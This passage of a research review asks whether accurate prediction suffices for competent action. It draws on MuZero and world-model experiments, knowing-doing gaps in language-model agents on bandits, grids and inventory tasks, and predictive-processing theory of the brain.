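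Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether the agent would later step onto each square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square and which way. The classifiers did this far better from the internal activity than from the board alone, so the agent itself had probably computed the answers.

Together, these readings form a map of the agent's intended routes. In the examples the researchers examined, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they changed when one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before starting, the map became more accurate.

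Such a map could exist without affecting what the agent does, so Bush and colleagues edited it. They designed puzzles in which the agent normally takes a short route instead of a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that the map marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they changed. When they tried to make it push a box the long way round, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size had the desired effect in only 4% to 34% of cases.

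This agent predicts where its moves will lead and acts on those predictions, although nobody trained it to predict anything. That supports the necessity version more directly than the theorems do, because it shows a successful agent using the knowledge. But the evidence comes mainly from one small agent in a puzzle that is hard to solve without looking ahead. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a maze game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

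### Accurate models that lead to bad actions

Most model-based agents train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to choose actions that earn rewards. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "objective mismatch" for the problem that a model trained for accurate prediction may not be the one that produces the best actions.

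An experiment on cart-pole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, showed that a model can predict slightly better and still lead to much worse control. The researchers started with a model that let the agent earn a reward of 176, close to the best scores of about 180. They then searched for small changes that would reduce the reward without making the predictions worse. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the model, cut the reward to 98 while slightly improving the prediction score. The original and altered models led to similar plans except at one moment, when a small error changed the agent's action. An average over thousands of predictions can easily hide such an error.

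This was deliberate sabotage, so it does not show how often the problem occurs. But Lambert and colleagues also compared 1,000 cart-pole models trained in the usual way. More accurate models tended to yield higher rewards when accuracy was measured in the situations an expert controller encounters, but there was no clear relationship when it was measured across all possible situations. Much of the broader measure reflected accuracy in situations that a competent agent never gets into.

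An obvious remedy is to give more weight to errors near the best course of action. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best course in advance. Training only on situations very close to that course made performance worse, because the agent then lacked reliable predictions for recovering from a small mistake.

### Predicting only what matters

A more radical response is to stop asking the model to predict everything. A model of a racing game can get the clouds and the crowd completely wrong and still show which turn wins the race. In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues called such a model value-equivalent if it is right about rewards and values, whatever else it gets wrong. In a game without chance, a value-equivalent model satisfies

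r̂ + γ·v(ŝ′) = r + γ·v(s′),

where r and s′ are the real reward and next state, r̂ and ŝ′ are the model's predictions, v gives the value of a state and γ is the discount factor. The predicted state can differ from the real one as long as both sides are equal. A model that is value-equivalent for every possible policy is good enough for perfect planning.

DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, learns this kind of model. Before each move, it turns its recent observations into an internal state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. Its model takes an internal state and an action and predicts a reward and the next internal state. MuZero also predicts a value for any internal state and makes a first guess, called the policy prior, at which actions are good there.

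MuZero then searches through imagined moves. At each imagined position it follows the action with the highest score

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the action's average result so far, P is its probability under the policy prior, n is how many times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all actions at that position, and c is about 1.25. When the search reaches a new position, the search adds it to the tree and uses the predicted value to update the average results along the path. After a set number of rounds, MuZero picks its real move, favouring the actions the search tried most often.

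The formula makes the search favour familiar actions. Suppose it has tried action A nine times and action B once, and the prior gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The second term is then 0.36 for A and 0.20 for B. The search will try A a tenth time unless B's average result is at least 0.16 better.

MuZero trains its model by running it alongside stretches of real play. The predicted rewards should match the real ones, the predicted values should match the rewards that followed, and the policy prior should match the choices the search made. MuZero never has to predict what the board or screen will look like.

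This approach saves effort but has drawbacks. Dreamer 3, which learns to reconstruct everything it sees, outscored MuZero on a standard set of 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation. A model that is right only about one set of rewards may also be useless for another. If the goal of the racing game changed from winning to photographing the crowd, the agent would have to learn about the crowd from scratch. The same follows from Harwood and colleagues' proof that perfect performance on one task requires only a small part of a world model. Value equivalence for a single task is therefore a poor basis for strategic competence, which involves varied goals.

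### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

MuZero's model is also not fully value-equivalent. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of dozens of trained MuZero agents with what really happened in cart-pole, a moon-landing game and the Atari game Breakout. For the agent's own behaviour, the model predicted rewards almost perfectly over short horizons, but its errors grew over five to ten steps. The model also tended to be less accurate for series of actions that the agent was less likely to take.

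That seriously limits an agent's ability to improve, because a better policy will involve actions the agent does not usually take. In cart-pole and the moon-landing game, models from early in training were very inaccurate at predicting how well the agents' later, better policies would perform. Searching deeper in such a model will not find a good policy if the model predicts that the policy will perform badly.

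He and colleagues then removed the policy prior, so that the search could explore freely, and replaced the predicted values with random play inside the model. In cart-pole, this search worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search using the game's real rules. In the other two games, it failed completely. The policy prior normally prevents such failures by keeping the search near actions whose results the model predicts well.

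This is a practical version of the problem with AIXI, the ideal predictor that can keep to a routine for ever because its predictions about everything else are wrong. MuZero avoids this problem because it sometimes tries less favoured actions in the real game, and its model learns from the results.

### How much looking ahead adds

MuZero can use its model to learn or to choose moves. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) examined these uses separately in eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They scored agents on a scale where an untrained agent gets 0 and the complete MuZero gets 100.

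| Where MuZero uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead in training) | 46.7 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| To work out what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and also when tested | 100 |

An agent trained with search but tested without it kept about 90% of its performance. In a separate comparison, adding search at test time improved performance by only 7.4 percentage points. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed arm upright. Search during training mattered much more, but it rarely had to be deep. Looking two steps ahead gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go.

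Most of the benefit of a good predictive model can therefore end up as habit. The agent uses its predictions to work out good actions once, then takes them without looking ahead. This makes it hard to tell how much of an agent's skill comes from prediction, because an agent that makes no visible forecasts when it acts may have gained its skill from forecasts it made in training.

Hamrick and colleagues also came close to testing the sufficiency version directly. They replaced MuZero's learned model with the game's own simulator, which predicts every next state perfectly. The median gain over the complete MuZero was only about 2 points, perhaps partly because the agents had already practised the games at length and had little room to improve.

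A second test avoided this problem. The researchers trained agents on up to 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game, then tested them in mazes of a different kind. The perfect simulator helped, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, because the agents' value estimates and policy priors were wrong in unfamiliar mazes. Performance collapsed, even with the simulator, when the search tried all actions equally and so relied on value estimates for moves the agents seldom made.

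These agents had perfect predictions of each next step and still played badly. A defender of the thesis can reply that a value is also a forecast, for example of how much reward will follow if the agent goes left and then carries on as usual. That reply is fair, and it means the agents failed at long-range prediction. But it also makes the thesis less informative about real systems, because an accurate simulator does not provide good long-range forecasts by itself. The agent has to work them out, either by a huge amount of search or by learning from similar situations, and much of the difficulty lies in doing so.

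Planning helped more in other experiments. He and colleagues found that in all three games they tested, MuZero did substantially better with search than without it throughout training. They suggest that Hamrick and colleagues' agents may have gained little because their policies were already close to optimal. *Procedural generalization by planning with self-supervised world models* identifies planning as one of three factors in how well MuZero performs on new, automatically generated levels. Planning probably helps most when the situation is new, provided the agent's value estimates are still roughly right there.

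### Judging video models by what robots do

Video generators can now produce convincing footage of almost anything, and many researchers see them as possible world models for robots. A closed-loop test can show whether they work for this by measuring how well an agent acts when using one. In *World-in-World*, a set of such tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), one AI system proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of where each would lead, and the agent carries out the plan that looks best. The agent then observes the result and repeats the process.

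In one task, an agent in a simulated house had to identify an object that was partly hidden or at a difficult angle. It succeeded in 50.3% of cases without a world model and in 62.6% when its world model was the video generator Wan2.1, which had been further trained on footage paired with actions. In another task, the agent had to find the spot from which someone had taken a photograph, and Wan2.1 raised its success rate from 35.4% to 45.1%. With a smaller generator, SVD, simulating 11 possible futures per episode instead of 3 raised the success rate at identifying objects from 53.4% to 61.0%.

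Agents did better when their video model predicted the consequences of their actions more accurately. Zhang and colleagues call this controllability, and measured it by comparing the view a model predicted after an action with the real view. The best-looking videos did not lead to the best results. After extra training on actions, SVD, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 61.0% at identifying objects, compared with 58.3% for an unadapted Wan2.1 with 14 billion.

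Robot arms were harder. The best world model raised success at moving objects from 44.5% to 46.5%, four more successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think the models can't yet predict contact between objects precisely enough. A weaker controller improved much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%.

The same tests also compare the effect of better predictions with that of better options, which is rare. In the photograph task, a simple rule for proposing plans succeeded 2.1% of the time alone and 22.9% with Wan2.1's predictions. When a large vision-language model proposed the plans instead, success with the same predictor rose to 45.1%. With that proposer, success ranged only from 36.1% to 46.5% across 16 versions of the world models. So the source of the options mattered more in this task than the choice of predictor, which counts against the variation version. But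 in identifying objects, the simple rule and the vision-language model did equally well with the same predictor, at about 63%. Which factor matters more therefore depends on whether good options are hard to find.

In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight video generators a picture of a scene and a task for a robot, such as putting one object into another. Each model generated a video of the robot doing the task. Software then extracted the arm's path from the video, and a simulated robot followed it. A robot cannot carry out a video in which the arm passes through a table, even though the video may look fine.

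Over 101 tasks, several models produced some videos that a robot could follow to complete the task, so they had learned something about physics from ordinary footage. But visual quality was a poor guide to success, and the models with the best-looking videos often failed. A model trained specifically on robots did not consistently beat the general ones. Some failures may be due to the software's errors in estimating depth and grip from flat images. Even so, the results agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who did not have to extract movements from video.

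### Options not yet taken

In some tests, good predictions do prove useful. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model built to replace real robots in testing. A robot's control policy repeatedly receives generated camera views and joint positions, chooses an action and receives the predicted result. Across three policies and four tasks, success rates inside ProWorld had a correlation of 0.95 with those of real robots, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models. These figures are rough because they come from only 12 pairs of results, but a correlation of 0.95 would be very unlikely if the predictions were no good.

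ProWorld is built to predict failure. Most robot recordings show people doing a task correctly, so a model trained on them may predict a successful lift when the robot misses its grasp. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues added simulated recordings of robots missing, dropping and knocking things over. The correlation between apparent and actual success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, but the model overestimated weak policies less. According to the lines the researchers fitted to the results, a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 26% of the time without this training and 19% with it, which is still nearly double the true rate.

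ProWorld's results are for fixed policies, which do not change in response to its predictions. Training a policy inside a world model demands more of the model, because the training will favour any action whose results the model overestimates. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human behaviour and MuZero's policy prior both limit this problem, but they also make it harder for the agent to discover anything new.

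The predictions that matter for competence are therefore about what would happen if the agent took its various options, including ones that fail and ones it has never tried.

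## Experiments on language models that know but do not act

Language models allow the most direct tests of the sufficiency version of the thesis because they can write down what they know before they act. If the knowledge is right and the action is still wrong, better knowledge would not have helped. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such failures by their common name, the knowing-doing gap, and describes models that can write out a correct algorithm for a problem but cannot carry it out.

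### Ignoring one's own calculations

The usual test is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player faces several buttons, each with its own unknown average payout, and has 50 turns to collect as much as possible. A greedy player keeps pressing the best button found so far and may never discover a better one. A well-known algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound, avoids this. In one common form, it gives each button the score

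average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of turns so far and n is how often the player has pressed that button. It then presses the button with the highest score. An untried button has an infinite score, so UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 bandit problems. The model gave the top score to the right button 87% of the time, which they counted as a correct calculation. Even when its calculation was correct, the model made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the best choice only 21% of the time. These two figures may be shares of all decisions, not only of those with a correct calculation, but even then the model acted on a correct calculation only about a quarter of the time.

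For example, in one answer the model had tried only two of the buttons, and it correctly wrote that the others had infinite scores. It added "We'll explore these later", declared that green had the highest score, at 1.47, and pressed green. The model clearly failed to use what it knew, but what it knew was a method for choosing a button, not a forecast of the reward. Nobody asked it what reward it expected from an untried button. The experiment therefore shows that a model can fail to follow a method it has just written out, which is weaker than showing that it acts against its own accurate forecasts.

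The model also failed mostly because it explored too little. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start, its results came close to UCB's. It could choose well among buttons it had already tried, but did not search for better ones.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma 2 models on their own written reasoning, rewarding them for what their actions earned. Regret fell, and the smallest model tried 12% more of the available buttons. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 when the prompt listed the legal moves. Without the list, the trained model averaged only 0.45, so part of its performance depended on being given the legal moves.

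Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they give no figure for the gap after training. They measured it in the untrained 27B model, and their main training results are for the two smaller ones. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the test with three buttons and offers a rough substitute for the missing figure. After a correct calculation, Qwen2.5-7B took the correct action 41.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for PaperGuide-7B, a model trained to read research papers. But both calculated correctly on fewer than 17% of turns, so their main problem was not knowing what to do.

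### Dividing the loss between belief and action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of an agent's loss comes from its beliefs and how much from failing to act on them. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. At each step the model saw the whole map as text, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 decisions.

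To do this, the researchers had to estimate the model's beliefs and goals. For beliefs, they trained classifiers to infer from the model's internal activity where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. For goals, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the values that best explain an agent's choices. If the model tends to step towards the key, for example, squares near the key get high values.

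They then calculated the expected loss Δ, which is how much value the agent can expect to lose compared with one that knows its exact situation. If g(s, a) is the value of where action a leads from state s, and E is an average over the agent's beliefs about s, then Δ = R + I, with

R = max E[g(s, b)] − E[g(s, a)],

I = E[max g(s, b)] − max E[g(s, b)],

where a is the action taken and each maximum is over all possible actions b. R is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the best action by the agent's own beliefs. I is the value of the missing information, the extra the agent could expect to gain if it knew its state before choosing.

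Suppose a walker reaches one of two forks that look the same. At fork A, the left path is worth 10 and the right path nothing, and at fork B the values are reversed. The walker thinks there is a 70% chance that this is fork A, so going left is worth 7 on average and going right is worth 3. Someone who knew which fork it was would always get 10. A walker who goes left loses 3 on average, all for lack of information. A walker who goes right loses 7 on average, of which 3 is still due to lack of information and 4 is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the path that the walker's own beliefs favor.

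| Belief that this is fork A | Path taken | Expected loss Δ | Belief-action gap R | Missing information I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Right | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 70% | Left | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 55% | Left | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Right | 5 | 0 | 5 |

From the first row to the third, the walker becomes less sure of the fork but starts to act on its beliefs, so R falls and I rises. Okcu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared gpt-oss-20b's moves after reasoning with its moves when forced to answer at once.

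| Average per decision | All decisions, no reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | New states, no reasoning | New states, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Missing information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Across all decisions, the belief-action gap made up 69% of the loss without reasoning and 46% with it. The last two columns are a fairer test because they cover 762 decisions in states that the classifiers had not seen in training. A classifier that has memorised a state can make the model's beliefs look sharper than they are. In the unseen states, the gap made up 45% of the loss without reasoning and 30% with it, and the total loss hardly changed.

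These numbers depend heavily on the two estimates. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning and 29.2% of those it made without reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. If the inferred values are wrong, the model could act perfectly on its actual goals and still appear to have a large belief-action gap.

Another problem is that some of the fall in R may come from the classifiers used to estimate beliefs, rather than from better decisions. The classifiers found the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning, but only 13.1% afterwards. Since the map was in the prompt throughout, the model probably hadn't lost track of its position, which may just have been harder to detect in the last few words of its reasoning. Vaguer belief estimates tend to reduce R automatically. In the last row of the walker's table,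 for example, the belief is 50%, so both paths look equally good and no choice can produce a gap.

Other evidence in the study doesn't rely on these estimates. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, each time checking which move it preferred and asking it six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

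So mistakes about its immediate surroundings rarely explain why the model changed its decision. But the six questions cover only what the agent has or is next to, and it might have switched because it misjudged the route several moves ahead. The belief-action gap here is partly between knowing the present and acting, while the thesis is about predicting what comes next.

The model's own text had a much stronger influence. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, it switched to that move every time its confidence in the first choice was below 70%. Even when its confidence was at least 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time.

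### Games with known payoffs

When a game states its payoffs, researchers don't have to guess a model's goal. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open models on a repeated two-choice game, a form of poker and a word game in which one player has a hidden identity. As in the grid experiment, the researchers used classifiers to extract beliefs, such as how often an opponent would choose each action, from the models' internal activity. These beliefs were usually more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions.

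Playing optimally on the extracted beliefs would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. This is better evidence than the grid experiment that predicting well isn't sufficient for acting well, because the beliefs are about what an opponent will do and the payoffs are known. Writing the beliefs into the prompt didn't reliably improve play, so the problem was not just that the models had trouble accessing them. However, the prompt for the repeated game required the models to answer with only a single letter, which discourages the written reasoning that seemed to help gpt-oss-20b on the grid.

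### A perfect simulator on request

Another way to hold knowledge fixed is to give an agent perfect predictions and see whether it uses them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can interpret images on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling through, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. Before each move, a model could try an action in an exact copy of its environment and see the true result without changing the original.

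| Model | Episodes in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
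| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better with the simulator, by a point or two, which could be chance. Six others did worse, by 4 to 8 points. When the researchers made the models simulate before acting, average performance fell on all four tasks.

Reluctance to use the simulator is only part of the explanation, because some models hardly used it and others used it almost constantly. In the frozen lake game, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick had access to the same perfect predictions. GPT-5 used the simulator in 20% of episodes, and its success rate rose from 77% to 89%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in 98% of episodes, and its success rate fell from 70% to 66%. The models rarely simulated in a second set of tasks, which asked questions about pictures, but there the simulator was Wan2.1, an imperfect video generator.

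The experiment by Qian and colleagues separates having predictions from using them because the models themselves had to decide when to simulate, choose an action to try, interpret the result and act on it. With an exact simulator, a wrong prediction of the next state cannot explain a failure at any of these steps. In the closed-loop tests described earlier, a fixed procedure simulated the plans and compared the results, and even imperfect predictions helped.

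As in Hamrick and colleagues' maze tests, though, an exact simulator does not provide long-range forecasts. Each query tries an action from the current state and shows what happens next, but a bad push in Sokoban may make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the problem becomes apparent. No model solved more than 14% of the Sokoban puzzles.

Using GPT-4o to classify the failures, Qian and colleagues often found models planning over and over or repeating the same actions. Episodes with more simulator calls were less successful, though this may be because models call the simulator more when they are already stuck. Simulation can also help. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes a system called MCP-Cosmos, in which agents simulated and refined their plans before using software tools and succeeded more often. The survey calls the question of when to simulate a central open challenge.

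### Is choosing also predicting?

A defender of the thesis can argue that these are still failures of prediction. To decide whether to use a simulator, an agent has to judge whether the answer is likely to change its next move and whether the change would be worth the delay. To decide whether to trust the result, it has to judge how reliable the simulator is compared with its own guess. These judgments are predictions about the agent's own thinking. On this view, Llama 4 Maverick could not predict when a simulation would help or what it would do with the answer.

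This reply is substantive if researchers can measure those predictions separately from the choices they are supposed to explain. Before each move, they could ask a model for the probability that a simulation would lead it to a better action. They could then run the simulation anyway and use the result to calculate a Brier score for the predictions. If training improved the scores and the models then used the simulator better, that would support the thesis. If a model predicted well but still did not use simulations it had rated likely to help, that would count against the thesis.

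The reply becomes empty when the only evidence of a bad prediction is the bad choice itself. For example, someone could insist that the model that walked into a wall it had reported must, at some level, have predicted that the move would work. On that reasoning, every choice would imply a matching prediction, so no experiment could show an agent failing to act on what it predicts. Sotala's broad definition of prediction has the same problem.

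The reply also leads to a regress. If an agent needed a second prediction before it could act on the first, it would need a third before acting on the second, and so on, and it would never act. At some point a prediction has to produce an action directly, and agents may differ in how reliably this happens. When Gemma 2 pressed green, it had already written that the untried buttons had infinite scores, so a more accurate score would not have helped.

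### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and some of their faults are weaker in newer models. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on bandits with three options. When the options had meaningless names, the model did as well as the UCB algorithm, with a regret of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means always making the worst choice. Its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing recommendation task where the names made the worst item look like the best. The higher regret there came from a false expectation about the clothes, not from a failure to act on a true one.

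The bidding errors in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which tests models in simulated auctions, also come from faulty knowledge. Whenever GPT-5 formally derived a bidding strategy, it bid exactly the right amount. Claude Sonnet 5's bids were off by an average of $1.55, entirely because it derived the strategy for a different kind of auction in 145 of its plans.

A much larger test found similar results for a model that reasons. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared 17 fast systems, which choose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which reasons first. In each of 19,663 situations, a system chose an action and separately answered factual questions, such as what it was carrying or whether its last action had worked. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 88.4% of the time, and in 85% of the cases where it chose wrongly, it answered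 all the factual questions correctly.

Many of the "errors" that make this knowing-doing gap look large were good moves that the answer key had left out. When the researchers replayed the supposed errors that followed correct answers in three simulated worlds, GPT-6.1's action was as good as any other in 34%, 64% or 96% of cases, depending on the world.

Li and colleagues therefore wrote 1,200 situations in which an ordered list of rules and a few facts determined the right action. Qwen3.8-27B, used without reasoning, chose correctly 99.4% of the time when it received only the facts. When it had to find them in a log of events, it chose correctly 79.7% of the time, although it answered questions about the log almost perfectly. Adding those answers to the prompt raised its accuracy to 95.5%. GPT-6.1, which reasoned before choosing, chose correctly from the log 92.8% of the time. It had all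 the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Most of the others were misreadings, so false beliefs were a larger problem for this model than failing to act on what it knew.

In simulated household tasks, the main weakness of JEV, one of the fast systems, was working out what to do next. Giving it the relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while telling it the next intermediate goal raised it by 16.3. Dreamer 4 depended on written instructions in much the same way. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 95.3% of the time, and no such hint added more than 2.5 points.

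These experiments all involve single decisions, and newer models still show large gaps between knowing and acting over longer periods. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, 50 times each. Every week, a model read noisy signs of hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, wrote down what it thought was happening, and placed an order. All four models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week.

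Their results still differed widely. Deb and Krishnan scored costs on a scale where 0 is the result of a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs and 1 is the result of a statistical program that receives the same signs as the models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23. The last two would have done better on average by following the simple rule. The program has an advantage over the models because it has the true probabilities of each kind of trouble, but that cannot explain the differences between the models.

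Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at acting rather than at understanding their situation. But a model can identify a problem and still mispredict what an order will lead to. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had run out of stock and had identified the congestion at the port. It still ordered nothing, because it counted 104 units in transit as supply, though many of them were stuck behind the port. It may have misjudged when they would arrive. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates for four weeks and ordering 80 more units, when demand was about 20 a week and 117 were already on their way. It may have misjudged how long the closure would last.

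The statistical program makes such predictions explicitly. Each week, it simulates about 200 possible futures, estimates the cost of each possible action, and chooses the cheapest. The study therefore shows that a correct diagnosis is not enough for good management, but it doesn't show whether good forecasts would be enough. To find out, researchers would have to ask the models to forecast the cost of several possible orders, then check whether they place the one they forecast to be cheapest. None of these experiments on newer models did so.

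## Evidence from brains and behaviour

The boldest version of the prediction thesis holds that predicting is all the brain does. In *Whatever next?* (2013), the philosopher Andy Clark described brains as "essentially prediction machines". Jakob Hohwy claimed in *The Predictive Mind*, published the same year, that one principle covers "perception and action and everything mental in between". If that were right, the sufficiency version would be true of people almost automatically, because their competence could consist only of prediction.

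### Guessing the input

The theory is called predictive processing. In an older account of vision, signals travel inwards from the eyes, and each brain area extracts more complex features than the last. In predictive processing, the higher areas also send down guesses about what the lower areas are about to register. The lower areas send back only the prediction error, which is the difference between the guess and the input, and the higher areas revise the guess until little error remains. Someone who glimpses a dark shape in the hall may first take it for a person. A person would have a face, so when no face appears, the error shifts the guess towards a coat on a hook. The brain also weights each error by its precision, an estimate of how reliable the signal is, so a glimpse in fog counts for less than a clear view.

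The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave the theory its best-known mathematical form. The surprise of an input o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability the brain's model assigns to that input. An input with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with 1% has a surprise of 4.6. Calculating surprise exactly would require summing over every possible cause of the input, which no brain could do. Friston proposes that the brain instead reduces a quantity it can calculate, called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. Better guesses about causes bring free energy down towards the surprise. To lower the surprise itself, the animal has to act to change its input.

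This extension to action is called active inference. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts how the arm will feel when it gets there. The prediction is false at first, and reflexes contract the muscles until it comes true. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, notes that this explains action "without invoking extrinsic ideas about goals, rewards or utility functions".

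A simulated arm can reach a target this way, given only the expectation that its finger will be drawn there. Harder problems need more than an expectation of reaching the goal. A car with a weak engine, stuck in a valley, has to reverse up one slope to gain the speed to climb the other. If it expected only to end up at the top, it would push uselessly against the hill. In a simulation, the car succeeded because its designers made it expect to keep speeding up everywhere except at the target. They had in effect supplied the strategy, much as Dreamer 4's designers supplied its list of instructions.

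The theory's specific predictions have had mixed success. In 2024, Rowan Hodson, Marishka Mehta and Ryan Smith reviewed the experiments and found modest support for the theory's account of perception, though simpler models without downward predictions could explain some of the positive results. Models of active inference fitted people's choices reasonably well, but few studies had checked whether rival models fitted them better. That year, Jacob Westerberg and colleagues also reported recordings from mice and monkeys that had learned a sequence of images. When an image broke the sequence, error signals appeared mainly in higher areas of the cortex, but according to the theory they should start in the early sensory areas and travel up.

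### Where the wants are

Planning needs a measure of how good a future course of action would be. The usual one is expected free energy, G, and an agent prefers the policy π with the lowest value:

G(π) = −I(s; o | π) − E[ln p̃(o)].

The first term is the epistemic value. I is the information the agent expects its future observations o to give it about the world's hidden state s. The second term is the pragmatic value. E averages over the observations the agent expects if it follows the policy, and p̃(o) is the probability of each observation under a second distribution that encodes what the agent wants. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) calls this distribution a goal prior, and other writers call it a prior preference. A hungry animal has a high p̃ for the taste of food even when it has no reason to expect food.

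Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two boxes outside a dark room. The animal can stay in the room, where there is no food, or go out and open one box, which will reveal where the food is. Opening the box provides ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. The table gives G for three animals that agree on these odds.

| What the animal "prefers" to observe | G if it stays | G if it opens a box | What it does |
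|---|---|---|---|
| Food 90%, no food 10% | 2.30 | 0.51 | Opens a box |
| Food 50%, no food 50% | 0.69 | 0.00 | Opens a box |
| Food 10%, no food 90% | 0.11 | 0.51 | Stays |

The first and third animals make identical forecasts but do opposite things. They differ only in p̃, which is a probability distribution in form only. *Active Inference with People* (2026) interprets the second term as expected utility, with a reward equal to the logarithm of p̃, and *Active inference* (2019) accepts that a reward function can be translated into a prior preference and back. According to *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024), the more notable departure from standard decision models is the epistemic term, which gives the agent a reason to explore.

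Kenny makes the same point by comparing animals with language models. A language model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, while an animal's predictions about its own future depend on its history and on the requirement that its sensations stay within the range in which it can live. That requirement is a goal, and no amount of forecasting skill would supply it.

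### The dark room

If avoiding surprise were an animal's only aim, it would do best to find a dark, silent room and never leave. Friston, Thornton and Clark debated this problem in a 2012 paper written as a conversation. Friston replied that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its input. A dark room's monotonous input is unsurprising only to an animal that expects darkness, such as one that evolved in caves. People expect food, movement and variety, so the room surprises them and they leave. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* includes aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration among these expectations, which natural selection can build in.

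In the same conversation, the theorist Thornton worries that a free choice of model makes the claim true by definition. The psychologists Sun and Firestone developed this objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). Under the theory, people leave the dark room because they predict that they won't stay, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. This kind of explanation fits anything a person might do. Sun and Firestone compare it to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed in 1959 as having no explanatory force.

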